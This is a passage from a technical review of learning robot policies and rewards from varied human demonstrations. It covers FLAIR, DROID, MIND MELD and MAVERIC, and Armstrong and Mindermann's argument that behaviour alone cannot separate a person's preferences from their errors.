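*Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) lists further drawbacks of MSRD. MSRD needs all its demonstrations at the start, and it learns how people's rewards are related but doesn't reuse one person's policy for another. The paper's algorithm became FLAIR, which was presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022).

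FLAIR needs no style labels. It first tries to reproduce each new demonstration with a weighted average of the actions its existing policies would take. It draws random sets of weights, runs the mixture each set produces, and measures how much the situations visited differ from those in the demonstration. If a mixture comes close enough, FLAIR keeps its weights and trains no new policy. Otherwise, it trains a new policy with AIRL and adds it as a new style only if it fits the demonstration better than the best mixture does.

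Averaging actions is risky, as the overtaking example showed, but FLAIR compares the mixtures with the demonstration, which should catch the bad ones. In table tennis, averaging can produce a sensible stroke, such as one that is 90% topspin and 10% lob.

The weights also help to train the style rewards. Let $\eta_j(\tau)$ be the total reward that style $j$ gives to a demonstration $\tau$, and let $\tau_{m_j}$ be the demonstration that introduced the style. If a new demonstration $\tau_i$ has weight $w_{ij}$ on that style, training pushes towards

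$$e^{\eta_j(\tau_i)}=w_{ij}\,e^{\eta_j(\tau_{m_j})}.$$

A demonstration with a weight of one quarter on slice should therefore get a total slice reward $\ln 4\approx1.39$ below that of the original slice. The paper presents this as a lemma, but the proof assumes the important step, that a weight of one quarter makes the demonstration a quarter as probable under the slice reward. Averaging movements doesn't guarantee that. On pole balancing, using this relationship as a training signal brought the style rewards much closer to the mixture weights and cut the policies' average penalty from 129.6 to 38.5. The task reward's correlation with the true task reward was about 0.95 with or without it.

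### What FLAIR gained

With ten demonstrations per task, FLAIR's policies earned more of the true task reward than those of AIRL or MSRD.

| Average return (closer to zero is better) | AIRL | MSRD | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | −172.7 | −166.4 | −38.5 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −7,418 | −9,895 | −6,347 |
| Two-legged walking | −30,637 | −74,166 | −7,064 |

The returns are so low partly because the simulations kept running after a failure, which let penalties build up. Chen and colleagues report that FLAIR improved on the better baseline by an average of 57%, although its lead over AIRL in the landing task wasn't statistically significant. All the methods had the same number of practice episodes, and AIRL trained a separate policy for each demonstration. MSRD did worse than AIRL on two of the three tasks even though it had the style labels, so splitting the reward evidently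 doesn't guarantee better policies.

FLAIR's task reward correlated with the true one at 0.953 for pole balancing, but only at 0.614 for landing and 0.582 for walking. These results beat both baselines, but the landing and walking correlations are far below MSRD's original 0.998, which suggests that recovering the shared goal gets much harder outside simple tasks.

The savings in practice look more robust. FLAIR's mixtures took 77% fewer episodes than AIRL needed to match their fit, and 79% fewer than MSRD needed. These figures probably understate the savings, because they leave out three of AIRL's ten policies and four of MSRD's that never matched FLAIR within 10,000 episodes.

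In a larger test with 100 demonstrations, FLAIR found 17 styles for pole balancing, 10 for landing and 6 for walking. Chen and colleagues had made 95 of the demonstrations by mixing five policies at random, so five styles would in principle have been enough. The test shows that FLAIR can compress data built from mixtures, but not whether real people's behaviour has that structure.

The table tennis study comes closer to answering that. One person demonstrated four strokes, and 28 students then demonstrated whichever stroke they preferred. For each student, the researchers chose the closest of 20 ready-made mixtures and also trained a policy from scratch. The students came back to watch the robot use the policies in no fixed order, and rated how well it did the task and matched their style.

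| Average rating | Closest mixture | From scratch | Least similar mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task (16–80) | 66.9 | 56.6 | 59.5 |
| Style (24–120) | 96.6 | 90.0 | 70.3 |

Per question, the closest mixture scored about 4.2 out of 5 on the task, against 3.5 for learning from scratch, and about 4.0 against 3.75 on style. The style difference is small, and its p-value of .032 is again one-tailed. Learning from scratch also had only 20 practice episodes, the same limit as FLAIR. Several students called the resulting strokes "jerky" or "noisy", and that jerkiness could have lowered both ratings.

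The study also doesn't test the split between goal and style. According to the supplement, the researchers trained the four basic policies with behaviour cloning and DAgger, then chose mixtures by comparing movements. The ratings therefore support reusing policies, but they don't show that the robot had learned what the students were trying to achieve.

Chen and colleagues name two limits of FLAIR. If the first few demonstrators are too similar, the task reward is biased and the strategies learned from them are a poor basis for the mixtures used to model later people. FLAIR can also lose what it learned earlier, because AIRL's rewards keep changing during training. They saw a slight decline from this over the 100 demonstrations.

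### DROID and the Mars rover

AIRL requires the policy to practise the task during training, which is impractical on Mars. *DROID* (Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) learns only from recordings. It estimates a reward together with Q-values, the total future reward expected from each action. It splits both into a shared part and a style part, and penalises the style parts. Since the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, the method shares knowledge across demonstrators about how to act as well as about what is worth achieving.

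The data came from 37 planners at NASA who chose waypoints for the Curiosity rover over 154 Martian days. (The sample sizes in the results table add up to 163, which matches the count in the abstract of *DROID* (2023) on the proceedings page.) DROID treated each planner as a separate style, though each had only two to five days of data. The evidence that the planners differed is thin. Only seven of the 666 pairs of planners differed significantly, mostly because of one unusual planner, and the planners had also faced different terrain.

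DROID still did well on days held out from training:

| Method | Final distance from the goal | Largest gap from the expert's path |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 0.277 | 6.144 |
| Behaviour cloning, one model per planner | 2.755 | 14.570 |
| Behaviour cloning, one model for all | 3.197 | 7.791 |
| Offline version of MSRD | 7.462 | 9.732 |

It ended 90% closer to the goal than the best baseline, though other methods came slightly closer to the experts' waypoints and assigned the experts' choices a higher probability. Offline MSRD splits only the reward and did poorly, so sharing knowledge about how to act seems to have mattered more with so little data per person.

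Jayanthi and colleagues also trained new policies using only the learned rewards. On the Mars task, these policies ended 0.433 from the goal, compared with 0.676 for the best baseline. On a simulated pole-balancing task, however, DROID's rewards led to paths that strayed further from the demonstrations than any other method's. DROID also brings back the need for labels, and it assumes that a planner's preferences don't change.

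### Other ways to divide the demonstrations

Multi-intention IRL infers several reward functions from a mixed set of demonstrations, and much of this work still learns the rewards separately. In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) group demonstrations by how similar the movements look, without considering which reward might explain them. A neural network turns each demonstration into a list of numbers, a clustering algorithm finds the groups without needing their number in advance, and ordinary IRL learns one reward per group.

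On a simulated arm, the method found 12 groups where the researchers had built in six behaviours. It had split each behaviour by whether the elbow pointed up or down, an unlabelled difference in style. The true reward depended only on the fingertip, so the extra detail made each group's reward less accurate. The average distance from the true reward, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.711, compared with 0.621 for the best version of an older method, Ess-InfoGAIL. When Mone and colleagues combined the groups' rewards by taking the highest value, the distance fell to 0.537. They link this to Chen and colleagues' split between task and style. Their method discovers styles that MSRD would need labels for, but it recovers the shared goal only after the further step of combining the groups' rewards.

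In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) look for shared prohibitions instead of a shared reward. In their small grid world, one artificial expert liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm correctly inferred from 20 unlabelled recordings that water was forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither expert had happened to visit them. This is similar to MSRD's difficulty with shared habits, because the algorithm can't distinguish what every expert happens to avoid from what every expert must avoid.

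People can also change their aims partway through a task. A driver may hurry along a main road and then drive very carefully near a school. FLAIR uses one set of weights for each whole demonstration, so it can only represent this driver as moderately hurried throughout or as a new style. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) instead estimates the intention at every step, so one demonstration can contain several intentions.

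## Correcting for each teacher's errors: MIND MELD

MIND MELD, which Gombolay's group presented in 2022, tries to remove the differences between demonstrators, whereas the methods described so far try to preserve them. It learns how each person's corrections to a robot tend to go wrong, then adjusts the corrections before the robot learns from them.

### Why people correct a robot badly

A car trained by behaviour cloning learns only from situations its demonstrator encountered. Once it drifts into other situations, it has no examples to copy, and its mistakes compound. DAgger avoids this by having the person correct the steering while the car drives itself, so the corrections cover the situations the car reaches.

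This works well if the corrections are right, but it is hard to steer a car that doesn't respond to the wheel. Some people turn the wheel too far and others not far enough, and some react too early or too late. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, the pilot for MIND MELD, cites evidence that DAgger can do worse than behaviour cloning when the teacher is human and the learner is a neural network.

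### How MIND MELD adjusts a correction

*MIND MELD*, by Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, begins with calibration. Each person watches pre-recorded drives, some successful and some not, and steers as they think the car should. At each moment, a path planner finds a route to the goal and a controller turns it into a steering angle $o_t$, which counts as the right answer. If the person steered $a_t$, the difference is $d_t=o_t-a_t$.

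As an invented example, take a teacher who always steers 30% too far. When the right answer is 100°, this teacher turns the wheel 130°, so the gap is −30°. In general $a=1.3\,o$, which gives

$$d=o-a=\frac{a}{1.3}-a\approx-0.23\,a.$$

The teacher turns the wheel 65° on a new drive, where nobody has worked out the correct angle. MIND MELD should subtract 15° and record 50°. But if a teacher who always steers 30% too little turns the wheel 65°, the correct angle is about 93°. The angle alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the network also needs a personal embedding for each teacher.

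The model has three parts:

- A recurrent network reads the person's corrections from shortly before moment $t$ to shortly after it, and condenses them into a list of numbers $z_t$.
- A second network takes $z_t$ and the embedding $w_p$ and predicts the gap $\hat d_t$. The adjusted correction is $a_t+\hat d_t$.
- A third network tries to recover $w_p$ from $z_t$ and $\hat d_t$, which pushes the embedding to carry information about the person's habits, as in Personalized Neural Trees.

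Reading past moment $t$ helps MIND MELD correct for a teacher's timing. If a teacher is always half a second late, the right correction for $t$ comes half a second after it. MIND MELD can look ahead because it adjusts the corrections after the drive ends.

The first network's only input is the steering, so it can rescale or shift someone's corrections, but it presumably can't detect when a person has steered towards the wrong side of an obstacle.

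Like Personalized Neural Trees, MIND MELD adjusts only the embedding for a new teacher. But it fits the embedding to the gaps between that person's behaviour and the right answers on the calibration drives, so it needs the right answers as well as the behaviour.

In the pilot, simulated teachers over- or under-corrected by a random amount, and some also corrected too late or too early. The model improved their corrections by 61% on the calibration drives and 55% on new ones. With 34 real people, it improved corrections on the calibration drives by 63%.

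### The driving study

In the main study, people taught a simulated car to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. The car received a camera image and its own position and motion, but not the location of the ball or the obstacles. The group first trained the model on calibration drives by 76 people. Another 42 people then did the calibration, gave one initial demonstration, and trained three cars in random order, one each with MIND MELD, DAgger and behaviour cloning.

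Schrum and colleagues report that the model improved the corrections by 55% for the people it was trained on and by 37.6% for the test participants. Both figures come from the calibration drives, whose correct answers were also used to fit the embeddings, so they may overstate the improvement on a new drive. The cars' performance is better evidence. With MIND MELD, they reached the goal 2.1 times as often as with DAgger and 2.6 times as often as with behaviour cloning. By the seventh round, every MIND MELD car had reached the goal at least once, which neither other method ever achieved.

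In her doctoral thesis, *Data-Driven Personalization Techniques to Account for Heterogeneity in Human-Machine Interaction* (2023), Schrum also tested whether the embedding has to belong to the right person. She adjusted each participant's corrections with the embedding of another participant, chosen at random, and retrained the cars.

| Training method | Average distance from the goal |
|---|---|
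| MIND MELD, own embedding | 20.4 |
| MIND MELD, another person's embedding | 22.2 |
| DAgger | 24.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 28.2 |

The right embedding did significantly better than the wrong one. But the wrong one still kept 2.6 of the 4.4 units by which MIND MELD beat DAgger, so more than half of the advantage apparently didn't depend on knowing who the teacher was. Perhaps most teachers share some errors, which any embedding helps to correct. (The comparison isn't exact, because the retrained cars reused corrections from the original sessions.)

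The embeddings correlated at −.47 with people's tendency to over- or under-correct and at .49 with their tendency to be early or late. The signs reflect only the arbitrary direction of the learned scales. Each correlation accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation. MIND MELD's lead over DAgger was larger for teachers who reacted later ($r=.36$). Schrum and colleagues had also predicted a larger lead for people who steer much too far, but they report the relationship only for timing.

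Participants also found the MIND MELD car more trustworthy, intelligent and likeable than the DAgger car, and less work to teach. They had the same job with both cars, so the MIND MELD car probably felt like less work because teaching a car is less tedious when it improves.

Most of the participants were students, their average age was about 22, and the test drive resembled the calibration drives. MIND MELD assumes that a person's habits stay the same across tasks and over time, but Schrum and colleagues expect them to change with longer use. The right answers don't have to be exact, since the method still beat DAgger when Schrum shifted them by 15%. Requiring a single right answer is a bigger problem, because if the planner goes left around an obstacle and the teacher prefers to go right, the method counts the whole difference as the teacher's error.

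### Teaching the teacher

Schrum points out that when a robot silently compensates for a teacher's bad corrections, the teacher has no reason to improve and will struggle with a robot that can't compensate. *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023) therefore uses the embedding to advise the teacher.

An added network predicts from the embedding how much the person over- or under-corrects and how early or late they act. This arranges the embeddings so that one straight line separates over-correctors from under-correctors and another separates early teachers from late ones. Both lines pass through the embedding of a hypothetical perfect teacher, for whom the model would predict no gap. The further a person's embedding is from a line, the stronger the advice, from "keep it up" to telling them to turn the wheel a lot less. Another network updates the embedding from the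 person's latest demonstrations, so they don't have to repeat the calibration after each round.

In the first of three studies Schrum describes, 27 people received helpful advice, deliberately bad advice or none about how far to turn the wheel. On that measure, their embeddings moved 0.33 closer to the perfect teacher's with good advice and 0.30 further away with bad advice, and barely moved with none. But people who learned to turn the wheel by the right amount got worse at timing.

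The second study, with 39 people, compared advice on both habits at once with advice on only the worse one. Advice on both worked better than no advice. Schrum calls it the best strategy, but it wasn't significantly better than advice on the worse habit alone.

In the third study, 60 people trained cars in three new environments. By the last environment, the cars whose teachers had received advice finished significantly closer to the goal ($p=.045$). The teachers improved significantly in how far they turned the wheel, but not in timing. Since the comparison group received neither advice nor silent correction, the study doesn't show whether it is better to teach people or to adjust their corrections.

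### MAVERIC and driving style

In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) treat differences between drivers as style instead of error. Their model learns a three-number embedding from a person's driving and uses it to predict that person's speed, following distance and lane changes. Conventional controllers then carry out these choices within safety limits.

The model can also make the car more or less aggressive than its user. During training, an extra layer learns to predict each driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. If this layer computes $S(w)=v\cdot w+b$, then moving the embedding to

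$$w'=w+\frac{15}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

raises the predicted score by exactly 15 points. Moving at right angles to $v$ leaves the score unchanged, so other aspects of the driving can vary while the predicted aggression stays the same.

The researchers trained the model on 30 people driving on a two-lane highway with light traffic, in a simulator that moves like a car, and then tested it on 24 others. It matched these drivers' speed with 93.6% accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81.0%. Participants rated the version with 15 extra points as more aggressive than the copy of their own driving, and the version with 15 fewer points as less aggressive.

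However, more than a fifth of them preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than a quarter preferred the cautious one. Conscientious people tended to favour caution, though Schrum and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. They also cite earlier research in which people wanted a car to drive the way they thought they drove, which often differed from how they actually drove. So even a perfect copy of someone's behaviour may not be what that person wants from a machine.

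### When behaviour can't separate preference from error

Suppose a driver always turns the wheel 130° around an obstacle where the planner would turn it 100°. MIND MELD would remove the extra 30° as an error, while MSRD, given the same drives, would keep it in a style reward. At most one of them can be right, and we couldn't tell which from more drives of the same kind.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly still knows only that $p(R)=\pi$. For any reward function whatsoever, some planner satisfies this equation. The driver's 130° fits all of these explanations:

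| What the driver wants | How the driver acts on it |
|---|---|
| To pass close to the obstacle | Steers 30% too far |
| To give the obstacle plenty of room | Steers perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | Turns the wheel 130° regardless |
| To avoid leaving plenty of room | Always does the worst thing for this goal |

The last two seem absurd, and the natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length $K$ of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Let $p_\pi$ be the planner in the third row, which follows $\pi$ whatever the reward. Then for any explanation $(p,R)$ that fits the behaviour,

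$$K(p_\pi,0)\ \le\ K(\pi)+c_1\ \le\ K(p,R)+c_1+c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The first step holds because a short instruction, "ignore the reward and do this", turns the policy into the explanation. The second holds because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. So the empty explanation is never much longer than the true one. The fourth row also survives, because it takes only a few extra symbols to reverse both the reward and the planner.

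They then argue, without proving it, that a realistic explanation is considerably longer than the empty one. It has to specify each bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A preference for simpler explanations would therefore count against the realistic one.

The result does depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the realistic explanation could be the shortest, but choosing that language would amount to assuming the answer. It also differs from the reward ambiguity that MSRD tries to reduce, since watching the person in many environments doesn't necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which say something about what people want or how they err and can't come from observation alone. Gombolay's group makes a different one for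 each method:

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Personalized Neural Trees | The action a person takes is the one to reproduce |
| MSRD and FLAIR | Demonstrators are nearly optimal, so consistent differences are preferences |
| MIND MELD | The planner is right for everyone, so consistent differences are errors |
| MAVERIC | A person's driving shows a style worth copying, with aggression adjustable |

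MIND MELD's assumption is reasonable for driving to an orange ball, since few people care how the car gets there. In someone's own car, the same assumption could lead the system to discard the owner's preference for keeping well clear of cyclists. Under MSRD's assumption, a robot could instead learn a teacher's slow reactions as a preference.

### Labels for quality

Alternatively, people can label demonstrations by quality. In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) describe estimating expertise without such labels as an ill-posed problem, because equally good demonstrations can look very different. Their method needs only some of the demonstrations to be labelled "good", "okay" or "bad". It cuts the labelled demonstrations into short segments and learns to score segments from better demonstrations above those from worse ones. It then scores the unlabelled demonstrations,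 and an imitation learner trains on the best.

They tested it on 300 demonstrations in which six people fitted a square nut onto a peg with a simulated robot. When the labelled and unlabelled demonstrations came from different people, 39 of the 50 that the method selected were good, compared with 18 of 50 chosen at random. A policy trained on the method's selection succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a random selection and 46% for only good demonstrations. On a physical robot stacking blocks, success rose from 50% to 80%, though over only ten trials.

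These results suggest that the score reflects an aspect of quality that carries over between people. If it reflected only the styles of the good demonstrators in the training data, it should have done much worse with new demonstrators. But the method keeps or discards whole demonstrations, so it loses the good parts of bad ones. Kuhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the line between high and low quality is often blurred and depends partly on the demonstrator's style. The normative assumption here comes from the labels, so if the labeller dislikes wide turns, the score will count them as bad driving.

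### Asking the teacher

Schrum proposes combining FLAIR with MIND MELD and having the robot ask people what they intended, so that it could keep the differences they meant and correct the rest. The group has since worked on communication in both directions. LIFI, a method in *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios* (2024), lets a person intervene when a robot makes a mistake. The robot then presents the feature it associates with its failure in terms the person can understand, and updates its policy. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for people and robots to reconcile their understanding of a task and of each other when those understandings differ enough to affect the work.

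Asking people what they want doesn't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because an answer is also behaviour. The robot still has to assume that people know what they want and say so, and Gombolay's warning about the "spherical human" gives reason to doubt that. Still, the robot could ask the driver who turns the wheel 130° "do you want to leave more room?", which most people could answer. Relying on the answer seems safer than deciding in advance that every such habit is a mistake or that none is.
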